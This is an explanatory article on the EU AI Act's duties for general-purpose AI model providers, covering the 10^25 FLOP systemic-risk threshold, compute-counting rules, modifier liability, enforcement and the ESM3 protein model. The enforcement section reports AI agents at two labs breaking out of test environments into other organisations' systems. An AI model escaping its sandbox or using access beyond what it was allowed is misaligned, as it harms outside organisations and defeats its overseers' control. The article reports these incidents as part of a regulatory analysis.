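# When a general-purpose AI model counts as a systemic risk, and when modifying one makes a firm responsible for it

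## What the AI Act asks of model providers, and who they are

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021, and the final text appeared in July 2024. Most of its provisions concern AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications, with stricter rules for riskier uses. During negotiations, the Council and the Parliament added a chapter on the models those products are built on. The Act therefore regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note on the law's timetable.

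A model here is the trained network that a product runs on, such as OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini or the models of the French company Mistral. Few companies train one from scratch, but many more build on a finished model, sometimes training it further on their own data. The Act places its model duties on the model's provider. A company that trains a model and sells it unchanged is clearly the provider, but once a second company alters the model, it becomes less clear who the provider is. This uncertainty matters most for models that the Act classes as having systemic risk, because their providers have much heavier duties.

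### Training compute

A large model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train it, a developer runs data through the network, measures how far the output falls from the target, adjusts the parameters slightly and repeats. All of this is arithmetic on numbers stored in a format called floating point. One addition or multiplication of such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it. The Act counts this total, while chip makers use nearly the same abbreviation for speed, measured in operations per second.

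The Commission treats 10^23 FLOP of training compute as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. The Act's presumption of systemic risk begins at 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times more. A chip that performed 10^15 operations a second without pause would need about three years to reach the lower figure and about 317 years to reach the higher one. Ten thousand such chips would together pass the lower figure in under three hours and the higher one in about twelve days. Real training runs take longer because chips rarely work at full speed.

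Compute serves as a proxy for capability because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable, and because a developer can estimate it before there is a finished model to test. Deciding which operations to count is harder than the definition suggests, as the next section explains.

### Three positions a firm can be in

A firm that builds someone else's model into its own product does not take on the Act's duties for model providers. If a bank runs a customer-service assistant on a model it reaches through OpenAI's interface, OpenAI is the model provider and the bank provides only the system. The Act's wording can mislead readers, because the European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces the Act's definitions, calls a firm that integrates a model into an AI system a "downstream provider". The law firm CMS notes in *General-purpose AI models* that the two roles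 can fall to different companies, with obligations at each level.

The bank still has duties under the rules for systems. For instance, since 2 August 2026, a company that offers a chatbot has had to make sure customers know they are talking to a machine. The bank mostly benefits from the rules for models. The model's provider must give it documentation, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the model rules, has opened a channel for downstream firms to report model providers that break them, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

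Under Article 3, a person or body is the provider of a general-purpose AI model if it develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and then puts it on the market under its own name or brand, even if it charges nothing. A company that hires a contractor to train a model is therefore the provider if the model is released under the company's name. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, which can be done through a programming interface, a download, a cloud service or an app. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that runs a reference site on the Act, explains that the law also covers a company outside Europe if it places its model on the EU market, either on its own or inside the company's own AI system.

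The second definition, of the model itself, is looser. According to Bundesnetzagentur's *General-purpose AI models*, a guide from the German regulator, the model must display "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and lend itself to integration into many downstream products. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. These criteria don't give engineers anything to measure, so the European Commission added a test in its published answers to common questions. It treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. It allows exceptions, so a large model that can only transcribe speech might not qualify, while a smaller one that can do a wide range of tasks might. A firm that modifies another company's model can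 also become a provider, though the Commission expects this to be rare. Its indicative threshold for the compute used in the modification is a third of the original model's training compute.

Providers of systemic-risk models have the strictest obligations, and the European Commission's *Article 51* page sets out two ways a model can enter this class. The first is to have high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes a model has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, but the provider can contest this. The second way is a Commission decision, made on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact under criteria in an annex to the Act. A model below the compute threshold can therefore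 still be classified as a systemic risk. The Commission must change the threshold by delegated act, a form of binding secondary legislation, when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The threshold in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 is still 10^25 FLOP.

The duties accumulate from one step to the next:

| Position | Provision | What the firm must do |
|---|---|---|
| Uses another company's model in a product | None of the model rules | Follow the Act's rules for AI systems where they apply |
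| Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Article 53 | Keep technical documentation; give information to firms that build on the model; adopt a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training data |
| | Article 54 | If established outside the EU, appoint a representative there before placing the model on the market |
| Provider of a systemic-risk model, in addition | Article 52 | Notify the Commission within two weeks |
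| | Article 55 | Evaluate the model; assess and mitigate systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; protect the model and its hardware against attack |

### What the duties involve

Article 53 mostly requires providers to write documents. The technical documentation covers the model's architecture, training, testing, data, computing resources and energy use, and the provider must give it to the AI Office on request. A separate document for downstream firms describes the tasks the model suits, its limits and the technical requirements for integration, and the provider must offer it without being asked. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the copyright policy must include a way to identify and respect rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining. Only the training-data summary has to be public, and it follows a template from the AI Office.

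Providers of systemic-risk models have much heavier duties, because they must do continuing work rather than just prepare documentation. The European Commission's *Article 52* page gives them two weeks to notify the Commission, counted from when the model has high-impact capabilities or when it "becomes known" that it will have them. A company that plans a training run past 10^25 FLOP may therefore have to notify before the run is over. It can argue in the notification that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it current.

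Under Article 55, the provider must then test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make it misbehave. The European Commission's list of the large-scale risks at issue covers cyberattacks, manipulation of people, damage to fundamental rights, AI that escapes human control, and nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological disasters. The provider must also secure both the model and its physical infrastructure so that nobody can steal the model. A firm that makes accounting software, for example, would need staff and procedures it has never had.

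A provider can show that it complies by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary and which the Commission accepts for this purpose. The European Commission's Q&A page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* reports that most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed. A provider that does not follow the code must show that it complies by other adequate means, which the Commission then assesses. European harmonised standards would give providers more certainty, because meeting one would create a legal presumption of conformity. According to the European Parliament note, however, the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models as of October 2026.

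### What open source removes

Providers of open-source models have lighter duties. Article 53 exempts them from both documentation duties, the file for the authorities and the information for downstream firms. The exemption applies if the licence lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, and if the weights (the trained parameters), the architecture and information on usage are public. The European Commission adds that an open-source provider outside the EU need not appoint a representative, and that the licence must allow all this without monetisation, a condition Article 53 does not spell out. A company that publishes its weights but charges for use, or forbids some uses, may not qualify for the exemption.

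The copyright policy and the training-data summary are still required in every case. Treating these two duties differently makes some sense, because publishing the weights lets other people inspect and run a model but does not show whether a newspaper's archive was in the training data.

The exemption for open models does not cover those with systemic risk. If an open model's training passes 10^25 FLOP, its provider must meet the full set of duties, including those on documentation, representatives, notification and evaluation. This is probably the hardest consequence of the classification for open developers, because they must assess and mitigate the risks of the model's use but cannot recall weights that others have already downloaded.

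### Which texts bind

The AI Act is legally binding, as are the delegated and implementing acts that the European Commission adopts under it. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give its interpretation of terms that the Act leaves open. The Commission acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but it commits to basing its enforcement on them and assessing each case individually.

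The 10^25 threshold is law, while the 10^23 test and the one-third criterion for modifiers are how the enforcer says it intends to apply the law. A court could reject either of the latter two. A firm that stays under them has no legal ruling in its favor, but it can reasonably expect the AI Office not to pursue it on that point, which is enough for most purposes.

The Commission probably did not revise its guidelines on general-purpose AI in 2026, so the text of 18 July 2025 is the one to work from. The doubt comes from Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update of 30 July 2026, which dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026 in one passage and to 28 April 2026 in another. The Commission's own page gives 18 July 2025 and, as of May 2026, listed no later version, which counts against an April revision. CMS was still citing the 2025 text in June. The April date most likely reflects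 an update to a web page, and the July date, exactly a year after the original, looks like a typing error. The 10^23 test and the open-source exemption that Mayer Brown describes were already in the 2025 guidelines. A revision would still be no surprise, since the guidelines end with a section on their own review and update (European Commission, 2025).

The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, banned systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, and moved AI-enabled machinery under separate product law. None of the changes that Mayer Brown lists alters the duties of model providers. In its consolidated text, the Commission flags passages that the Omnibus amended, and it flags none in Articles 51, 52 and 53.

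### Timetable and fines

The model duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that reached the market on or after that date. The AI Office could not enforce them for the first year, during which it held what it calls technical compliance dialogues. In March, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* that some smaller providers had been forthcoming, while larger ones hesitated to share information, including through the mandatory training-data summary.

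The enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Until then, a firm that builds on one of those older models may find that its provider has lawfully not yet published a training-data summary.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm guide *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The 3 percent figure is higher only when turnover exceeds €500 million, so the maximum for any smaller company is €15 million. A provider can also be fined for ignoring a request for information, answering it inaccurately or refusing access to a model. In serious cases, the AI Office may ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

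The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can demand access to a model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, up to the highest level the provider's own employees have. It can also require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings. Before imposing a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

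### Enforcement as of December 2026

The AI Office took the first formal step on 24 August 2026, when it sent requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests showed the office now expected companies to have checked whether their models met the criteria for general-purpose AI and for systemic risk. Providers of systemic-risk models received further questions on Article 55. The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

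Over the summer, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and into other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. As of 6 December, the Commission had announced no proceedings against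 either company, and a fine was some way off.

The office is also fairly small for the task. Shortly before the powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The office still prefers dialogue, and the European Commission says it may use the formal powers where dialogue is not sufficient. A small firm that modifies models is unlikely to be an early target, but that is a guess about priorities, and the firm is not exempt.

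The OpenAI and Anthropic cases raise a question that matters well beyond them, which is whether the Act applies to a model before its release. Both incidents happened during testing, and some lawyers conclude that the Commission has no power over them because the Act exempts research. The people who spoke to Bloomberg described another theory, under which the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. Article 3 favours the companies if the models in question were unreleased, because it excludes models in research, development or prototyping from the definition of a general-purpose AI model until they reach the market. But the duty to assess systemic risks, as the European Commission restates it, extends to risks that stem from a model's development, and that wording would have little effect if everything before release were outside the Act. No court has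 ruled on the question.

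## Counting a model's compute against the 10^25 line

Developers estimate the total number of operations in a training run, either from the size of the model and its training data or from the chips used. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allows both methods, and any other that the provider judges accurate to within 30 percent. Any reasonable method gives the same answer for a model far above or below the 10^25 line, but the answer for a model close to it can depend on which computation the provider includes. The annex also has rules on what to include.

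### Estimating from parameters and data

Text reaches a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in training, the network first makes a prediction (the forward pass) and then works backwards to find how each parameter should change (the backward pass). In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass costs about twice as much, which makes six operations per parameter per token:

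C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, with repeated tokens counted each time they are used. In one of the Commission's worked examples, the developer made 164 passes over 61 billion tokens to train a model, so D is about 10 trillion.

Llama 3.1 405B is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. Meta released it in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

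6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reported the same figure, which is nearly four times the line. The formula leaves out some of the computation that relates the tokens in a text to one another, which grows with the length of the text. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares the formula's result with a calculation that includes this work. The fuller calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 6 percent more. The gap is small because Meta trained mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens. A developer that trained mainly on very long texts would need the fuller calculation.

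Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, an open-weight model from 2024, has an estimated training compute below the line. Its 72 billion parameters and roughly 18 trillion tokens give about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, lists it at 7.9 × 10^24. If the true figure were 30 percent higher than Epoch's estimate, it would be 1.03 × 10^25, just over the line. The annex has no rule for a provider whose margin of error includes the threshold. Under the guidelines, providers compare their estimate with the line, so 7.9 × 10^24 probably counts as under it. The provider still has to document its method, assumptions and the uncertainty.

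Many large models are mixture-of-experts models, in which only some parts of the network work on any given token. According to Erben and colleagues, the formula should include only those active parameters. For example, a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, 40 billion of them active, trained on 30 trillion tokens would have a compute of 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the line. Using all trillion parameters would give 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, 18 times the line. The total parameter count of such a model is therefore a poor guide to its legal class. A firm that wants to check an open model needs the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens, and developers do not always publish both.

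### Estimating from chips

The second method needs no knowledge of the model's design:

C = N × L × H × U

A model's training compute is roughly N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L is the length of the run in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and U is the share of that peak the chips reached. The European Commission gives the example of an unnamed language model that took 370,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia H100s. With a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50 percent utilisation, the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

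Meta used 16,384 H100s for Llama 3.1 405B. At 40 percent utilisation, those chips would need about 68 days, or 27 million chip-hours, to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is plausible, since large modern runs usually last two to four months, according to Erben and colleagues. The weak point of this method is the utilisation figure, which they say typically ranges from 20 to 60 percent. Over that range, 27 million chip-hours could mean from 1.9 × 10^25 to 5.7 × 10^25 operations. Meta would be over the line either way, but a developer with a quarter of the chip-hours could be on either side of it and would need to measure its utilisation properly.

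Chips calculate faster when they store numbers in fewer bits, and 8-bit arithmetic typically runs about twice as fast as 16-bit. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so a provider that uses the chip formula must enter the peak speed for the format it trained in. If it enters the 16-bit speed for an 8-bit run, it will report about half the true total.

Erben and colleagues prefer the chip method for regulation because it is simple and reveals less about a model's design. The Commission requires only one estimate, but they recommend that providers report both, since a large difference would suggest an error or a false declaration. A practical drawback of the chip method is that it counts everything the hardware did, including work that the Commission's rules allow the provider to leave out.

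### What goes into the total

The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. In an annex, the Commission gives examples of compute to include and exclude, and warns that the list of exclusions may change as the technology does.

| Computation | Counted? | The Commission's reason or example |
|---|---|---|
| Any training that updates the model's parameters, including fine-tuning | Yes | It contributes directly to capabilities |
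| Generating synthetic data that is not public | Yes | If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps 10, all 100 count |
| Training any weights that the developer merged in or started from | Yes | They become part of the model |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No | Developers may be unable to tell it from other public data |
| Evaluations and adversarial testing | No | They diagnose the model without improving it |
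| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No | Only the researchers learn from them |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No | None given |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No | None given |
| Recomputing activations | No | The developer repeats the work only to save memory |

Activations are the intermediate results of the forward pass. The backward pass needs them again, but a developer short of memory may discard some and recalculate them.

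This broad count applies to the systemic-risk question. For the 10^23 test of whether a model is general-purpose, the Commission counts only computation that directly updates the parameters, so a developer can have two different, correct totals for the same model.

Synthetic data, which is training text written by another model or an earlier version of the same one, can add a lot to a model's compute total. Generating it takes only forward passes, which use about two operations per parameter per token. Having Llama 3.1 405B write a trillion tokens would take about 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or 8 percent of the 10^25 line. If the developer kept only one sample in ten, it would need 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP to end up with a trillion tokens, more than the whole training of Qwen-2.5 72B. A firm that buys such data, or generates it through another company's interface, may have no way to know how much compute went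 into it.

The exclusion for public data oddly rewards publishing. Under the annex's wording, the developer in this example could take 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP off its total by making the dataset public. The AI Office might well object, because the reason given for the exclusion hardly applies to a developer that made the data itself and knows where it came from.

Discarded samples count, but failed experiments in generating data do not, and the two are also hard to tell apart. The difference seems to be whether any of the batch was used to train the model. A developer that filters a large batch down to a small one has used the whole batch to make its selection, while one that abandons the batch has only learned from the attempt.

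Neither side of the list includes reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that score well. It probably counts in full, because the updates change the parameters and the attempts are effectively private synthetic data. The amounts can be substantial. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek used about 20 percent of its compute for the R1 model on training after the pre-training stage. The annex excludes the compute used to train the reward model that scores the attempts, but it has no rule on the compute used to run that model. Erben and colleagues would include the latter, which fits the Commission's general rule better than leaving it out.

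The Commission did not follow the study's advice on merged weights. Suppose a developer combines five models, each trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest model's compute, here 3 × 10^24 FLOP, because they think merging mostly pools existing abilities. The Commission counts the compute used to train all five, so the merged model's total is 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the line. This rule is harsher on people who merge models for modest gains, but it closes a loophole that the study concedes, in which a developer hides compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones.

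### Later training adds to the same model

Companies usually keep training a model after they release it. They correct faults, add skills and issue new versions, so the Commission had to decide whether to restart the compute count for each version.

The European Commission treats a model as beginning with its large pre-training run, the long first stage in which it acquires its general abilities. Anything the provider does to it afterwards, before or after release, still counts as development of the same model, as does work a contractor does on the provider's behalf. The Commission chose this broad reading because techniques such as merging and distillation make it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins.

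Alibaba would therefore reach the line if it trained Qwen-2.5 72B with another 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of what it has already used. A new version number would not reset the total. Starting a fresh pre-training run from the old weights would not reset it either, because the compute used to produce those weights carries over.

A provider therefore has to estimate the model's compute before the large run begins and, if the estimate is under the line, keep a running total for as long as it develops the model. In its notification, it gives the figure to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explains how it got that figure. Erben and colleagues think developers usually know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run starts that they will cross the line, because they have to reserve the chips by then.

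Recital 111, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, gives providers a possible argument against the same-model rule. It describes cumulative compute as covering activities meant to improve the model "prior to deployment", according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* page. A provider whose model crossed the line only through training after release could argue that this later compute does not count. The Commission would probably reply that each updated version is itself deployed after the training that produced it. No court has decided between the two readings. The rule covers only the original provider. When an unrelated company does the further training, the one-third criterion applies instead.

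### Why lawmakers chose compute

Lawmakers wanted to regulate capabilities. The recital treats compute as "one of the relevant approximations" of capabilities, given the state of the art when the Act entered into force. It calls 10^25 an "initial threshold" that the Commission should adjust over time and supplement with benchmarks.

Erben and colleagues defend the measure for four reasons. Developers can estimate compute before training, it tracks capability, outsiders can check it without seeing trade secrets, and it rises with cost, so the heaviest duties fall on companies that can afford them. They base the link between compute and capability partly on an earlier paper by Heim and Koessler (2024). Lennart Heim is an author of both works, so they are not independent endorsements. Erben and colleagues also reproduce Epoch AI's data on 231 language models, in which models trained with more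 compute tended to predict text better. They concede that the relation is much looser for individual tasks. Total compute is a poor guide to whether a particular model can write working malware, for example.

The best-known critic of compute thresholds is Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI developer Cohere when she wrote her 2024 essay against them. Cohere's policy paper *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) draws on the essay and disputes the inferences from compute to capability and from capability to risk. Cohere sells models, so it has a commercial interest in how the law classifies them, though that does not make the objections wrong.

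On the first step, Cohere points out that cleaner data, better fine-tuning and new designs can all improve a model without much extra compute. Its examples are small models that outperform far larger ones, such as the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 against the 180-billion-parameter Falcon. These examples are weaker than they look, because they compare parameters, while the Act's threshold is set in operations. A small model that beats a large one may not have used less training compute. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a model with 600 million parameters took more compute than one with 3.8 billion, because the smaller model's developer used about eleven times as much data. Cohere's broader point about efficiency still holds, and defenders of thresholds accept it.

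The second objection is harder to answer because a count of operations doesn't measure what data a model learned from, who can use it or what safeguards surround it, and how dangerous the model is depends on all three. The Act only partly addresses this, by letting the Commission designate models below the line and letting providers of models above it contest their classification.

Cohere also warned that developers would design around a threshold. Erben and colleagues are less worried, because training with less compute usually produces a weaker model, but they expect every detailed counting rule to reward some design that complies only on paper. Cohere also wrote that existing models were unlikely to meet the current thresholds. That was wrong for at least the EU threshold, since Epoch AI puts GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in 2023, at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

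The 2024 debate gave less attention to inference, the computation a model performs when people use it. Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, which makes them better at hard problems. None of that computation counts toward the training total, so two models with the same training compute can differ greatly in capability, depending on how much computation their operators use for each answer. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing inference, concludes that a training threshold is still useful for identifying models that may be highly capable, but that it does not govern what happens after training. That seems about right, and it is a reason to consider other evidence alongside training compute.

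The count also depends on honest reporting. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds no independent technical mechanism, in the EU or elsewhere, for checking that a declared figure is accurate or that a developer has declared every run. The Commission can inspect a provider's records and hosting infrastructure, which helps it check declared figures. To detect undeclared runs, Erben and colleagues suggest protecting employees who report violations and looking for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute.

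### How many models are above it

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly announced models with an estimated 10^25 FLOP or more, in a list that runs to about mid-2025. It thinks another 22 are below the line but cannot rule them out. It does not count fine-tuned variants separately, much as the Commission treats a provider's later versions as one model.

Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. Most leading developers do not publish the inputs for the formulas, so Epoch often estimates a model's compute from its test scores. When Epoch tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An outsider often cannot tell whether a model with compute between about 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 is above or below the line. The Act puts the duty to notify on the developer because the developer can tell.

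The number is certainly higher by now. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (April 2025) estimated that 23 models were above 10^25 at the end of 2024 and projected 165 by the end of 2028, with a high estimate of 306. Its yearly growth factors give a projection of about 77 for the end of 2026. Nobody seems to have published a full count since Epoch AI's. The Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, which would settle much of the question, but no such list appears to be public.

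The largest models far exceed the threshold. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimate in Epoch AI's data at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Our World in Data, a research publisher. That is 94 times the threshold. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* page says the least certain estimates in the database could be off by a factor of 31 in either direction. Even if GPT-6 Astra's estimate were 31 times too high, the model would still be at about three times the threshold. About half of the notable models in the database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones.

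### What efficiency does to a fixed number

According to Our World in Data, the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. For leading language models, Epoch AI estimates growth of about fivefold a year since 2020. Developers have also learned to get more from each operation. For example, Epoch AI's method for estimating compute from test scores put Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice what the model actually used. This one case is weak evidence given the method's usual error, but such efficiency gains are well established.

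These two trends are reasons to move the threshold in opposite directions. Because algorithms have improved, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP today can do more than one trained with the same amount in 2023, and some models below the line can now do what once took more than 10^25. A regulator that wanted to cover every model above a constant level of ability would therefore have to lower the line. But as compute gets cheaper and budgets grow, more models cross 10^25 each year, and a model just above the line falls further behind the best, so the line would have to rise to cover only the leading models.

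The recital does not settle the matter, since it lists both algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency as reasons to adjust the threshold. The definition of high-impact capabilities is more helpful because it refers to the most advanced models, which the European Commission reads as a standard that rises over time. On that reading, a threshold that covers models trained with about 1 percent of the compute of the largest is too low. The best argument against raising it is that a model does not become harmless when a better one appears. If the 2023 generation could help someone carry out a cyberattack, a cheaper model with the same ability still can. Erben and colleagues reply that society also adapts, partly by using newer models for defence, but they admit that the relation between capability and risk is poorly understood.

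### Proposals to move the line

Under Article 51(3), the Commission can amend the threshold and add benchmarks and other indicators through delegated acts. The European Parliament or the Council can object before a delegated act takes effect, so companies would have some warning of a change.

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They think thresholds work best when they single out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because the AI Office can properly examine only a limited number. Of the 25 models with a compute figure on Epoch AI's 2025 list, only xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 are above 10^26. Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral's two models on the list would no longer count as systemic risks unless the Commission designated them individually.

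Raising the threshold to 10^26 might reduce the number of models covered only briefly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, roughly as many as Epoch had found above 10^25 in mid-2025, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The projections are very uncertain, ranging from 10 models by 2027 in the cautious scenario to 80 in the aggressive one. But if compute keeps growing four- or fivefold a year, models will reach a threshold ten times higher only about a year and a half later.

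For this reason, most proposals include regular updates to the number. Erben and colleagues suggest twice-yearly reviews of how many models the threshold captures, what recent models can do and how far efficiency has improved. They also describe a threshold tied to the frontier, for example at a tenth of the largest known training run. With GPT-6 Astra as the reference, that would now be about 9.4 × 10^25, close to the fixed figure they recommend. Cohere also asked for thresholds that change over time, other measures of risk and clearer rules for counting compute.

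A threshold tied to the frontier would keep the number of regulated models manageable without constant legislation, but it would depend on compute figures that leading developers often keep secret. A company could also start a training run above the threshold and finish below it because a competitor had announced a larger run. Another option in the study is to set the threshold from the general trend in large runs, which would make it steadier. Scheduled reviews are slower but easier to plan around, so a firm deciding whether to build a compliance team would probably prefer them.

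LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for that year, based on an internal note that the news service MLex had seen. The Commission gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that by April, experts and EU governments had urged an update to the threshold and tens of additional models were about to cross it, but the Commission had not committed to a change.

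As of early December, the line is still 10^25 FLOP, and there is no sign of a delegated act to change it. A developer planning a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP may reasonably expect the line to rise at some point, but until it does, the developer has to notify the Commission and meet the full set of duties.

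## ESM3: how capabilities can put a model in the class or take it out

The Commission can put a model trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP in the systemic-risk class, and the provider of a model above that threshold can argue that it should not be there. Both decisions depend on what the model can do. For example, one could argue for including ESM3, a model that designs proteins, because some researchers think it could help someone make a biological weapon, even though its developers used about a ninth of the threshold compute.

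### What ESM3 can do

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into three-dimensional shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. The company EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3 on billions of natural proteins by hiding parts of each protein's sequence, structure and function until the model learned to fill them in. A scientist can therefore give ESM3 a partial description, such as the positions of a few atoms and a keyword for the desired function, and it will generate the rest.

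Biohub's *ESM3* page describes how the developers used the model to design a new green fluorescent protein, the kind that makes some jellyfish glow. They tested 96 of its designs in the laboratory and found a faintly glowing one that was unlike any known natural protein. They then had the model continue from that design and tested 96 more. The best was about as bright as natural fluorescent proteins, although it shared only 58 percent of its sequence with its closest known relative.

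The model comes in three sizes. Hayes et al. (2025), in *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, report very different compute totals for them:

| Version | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (open) | 1.4 billion | About 320 billion | 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP | Free download |
| Medium | 7.7 billion | About 550 billion | 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP | Through the developer's interface |
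| Large | 98.5 billion | About 1.8 trillion | 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP | Through the developer's interface |

Only the large version is above 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's rough sign that a model is general-purpose.

### The argument for designating it

Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) give the fullest legal analysis of the model in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*. They conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. They argue that ESM3 could make a biological attack easier, that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model can be read broadly enough to include it, and that it meets several of the criteria for designation. They want the Commission to use its existing power to designate ESM3 as a model with systemic risk, which would require the provider to assess and reduce the risk of misuse.

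To support the claim about danger, the researchers divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judge that ESM3 could ease four of them: designing the agent, building it, learning from tests and turning it into a weapon. They base these judgements on the model's documentation and acknowledge that they have no measurements to confirm them. They also cite Peppin and colleagues (2025), who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk.

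Qureshi and colleagues' analysis also relies on the small open version, because anyone can copy and run it, and this weakens their argument. According to Biohub's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the developers removed virus data from that version's training set, along with some proteins from organisms on a US list of dangerous agents. Hayes et al. compared it with a model trained with the same compute on unfiltered data. The filtering made the model much worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins and barely changed its other abilities. Qureshi and colleagues do not discuss the filtering. It doesn't remove every danger, since someone might train the missing data back in, but their argument is probably weakest for this version. The larger versions are more capable, and the developer controls access to them and filters their use.

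### Whether a protein model is general-purpose

Article 51 applies only to general-purpose models, so the Commission could not designate ESM3 based on its dangers alone. The model would first have to show "significant generality" and perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. It would also have to suit many downstream products, a condition it meets more easily because other software can use its predictions to screen or improve proteins.

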